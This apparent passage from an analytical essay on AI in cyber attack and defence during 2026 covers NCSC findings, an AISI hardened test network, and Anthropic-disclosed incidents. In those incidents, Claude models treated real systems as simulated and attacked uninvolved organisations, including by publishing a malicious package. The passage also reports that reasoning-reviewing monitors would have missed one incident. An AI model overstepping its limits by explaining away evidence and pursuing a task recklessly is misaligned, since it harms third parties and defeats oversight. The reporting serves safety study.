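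The attacks exploited old weaknesses. An attacker may now find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without producing new kinds. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, by 2027, AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

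The apparent size of the rise depends partly on which attacks victims notice. Current tools are easy to detect, so AI-assisted attacks may be overrepresented among reported attacks. The NCSC warns that future tools may be harder to detect, in which case the same number of attacks would produce fewer reports.

An increase in attacks is not in itself escalation. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States and three other countries warned that AI could soon transform cyber operations. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but when *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported this in September, there had been no comparable rise in attacks. The attacks that autumn mostly exploited weaknesses that better practice would have removed. Because so many organisations lacked older defences, attackers had little need to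 overcome new ones.

### New techniques in a test network

Tests suggest that AI will not remain limited to familiar attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12. In April, a model had only just completed, for the first time, an earlier AISI test that simulated a small and weakly defended network.

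The models received a goal but no method. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This is strong evidence that a model can devise new techniques by itself, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against a defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, an important Windows protection was missing, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. Most importantly for the question of competition, no person or AI responded to the attack. The network's automatic protection, like the frozen Go programs, could not adapt, and a real security team would have had hours to notice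 the intruder.

### Why automated defence has lagged

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attacking program gets immediate feedback on whether it got in, while a defending program often gets none on whether a change prevented anything. A faulty fix can also shut down the company it was meant to protect as thoroughly as an attack could, so Chismon says a person still has to weigh each defensive action. He suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and judging others partly by how far their effects reach and whether someone can reverse them.

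The lack of feedback resembles disengagement in the experiments. But Chismon's argument applies less to finding and fixing faults before an attack, because a defender can run the attacker's test on a copy of the system. The NCSC plans to use AI in this way. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks in real time. Chismon said in September that such defence was not ready, and the NCSC has not yet reported results. In the attacks of 2026, AI therefore mostly faced defences run by people.

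Automated defence could also lead to escalation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that every known way of protecting a machine-learning system from one form of deception leaves it open to another. A state relying on such defences may therefore want to know which deception its adversary will use, and breaking into the adversary's network may be the best way to find out. The adversary could easily mistake this for preparation for an attack. Core War programs both attack and defend, but even a separate defensive system could lead its owner to attack. CSET calls its forecast speculative, and the attacks the NCSC described do not test it, because the attackers were mostly exploiting ordinary weaknesses.

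### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the most serious AI security incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Anthropic disclosed four in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

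Each run involved one copy of Claude working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no rival AI, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The organisations the models attacked were not part of the exercise and did not know it was happening. These incidents are therefore evidence about how far a model may go to complete a task, not about escalation between AI systems.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that it was real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic was assessing its own models,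 but it has given METR, an outside evaluator, access to the records for an independent investigation.

Competition might have contributed earlier, if training rewarded success too narrowly or the company hurried to keep up with rivals. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Steady selection for recklessness would not produce this decline, but three models from one company are too few to test Hendrycks's argument about a whole industry. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

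Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin reports that most of the models from these companies and Anthropic got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The attacks that the NCSC described in November relied on similarly basic means.

Anthropic then checked whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents, which is relevant to the proposals to have AI systems watch each other. New monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed.
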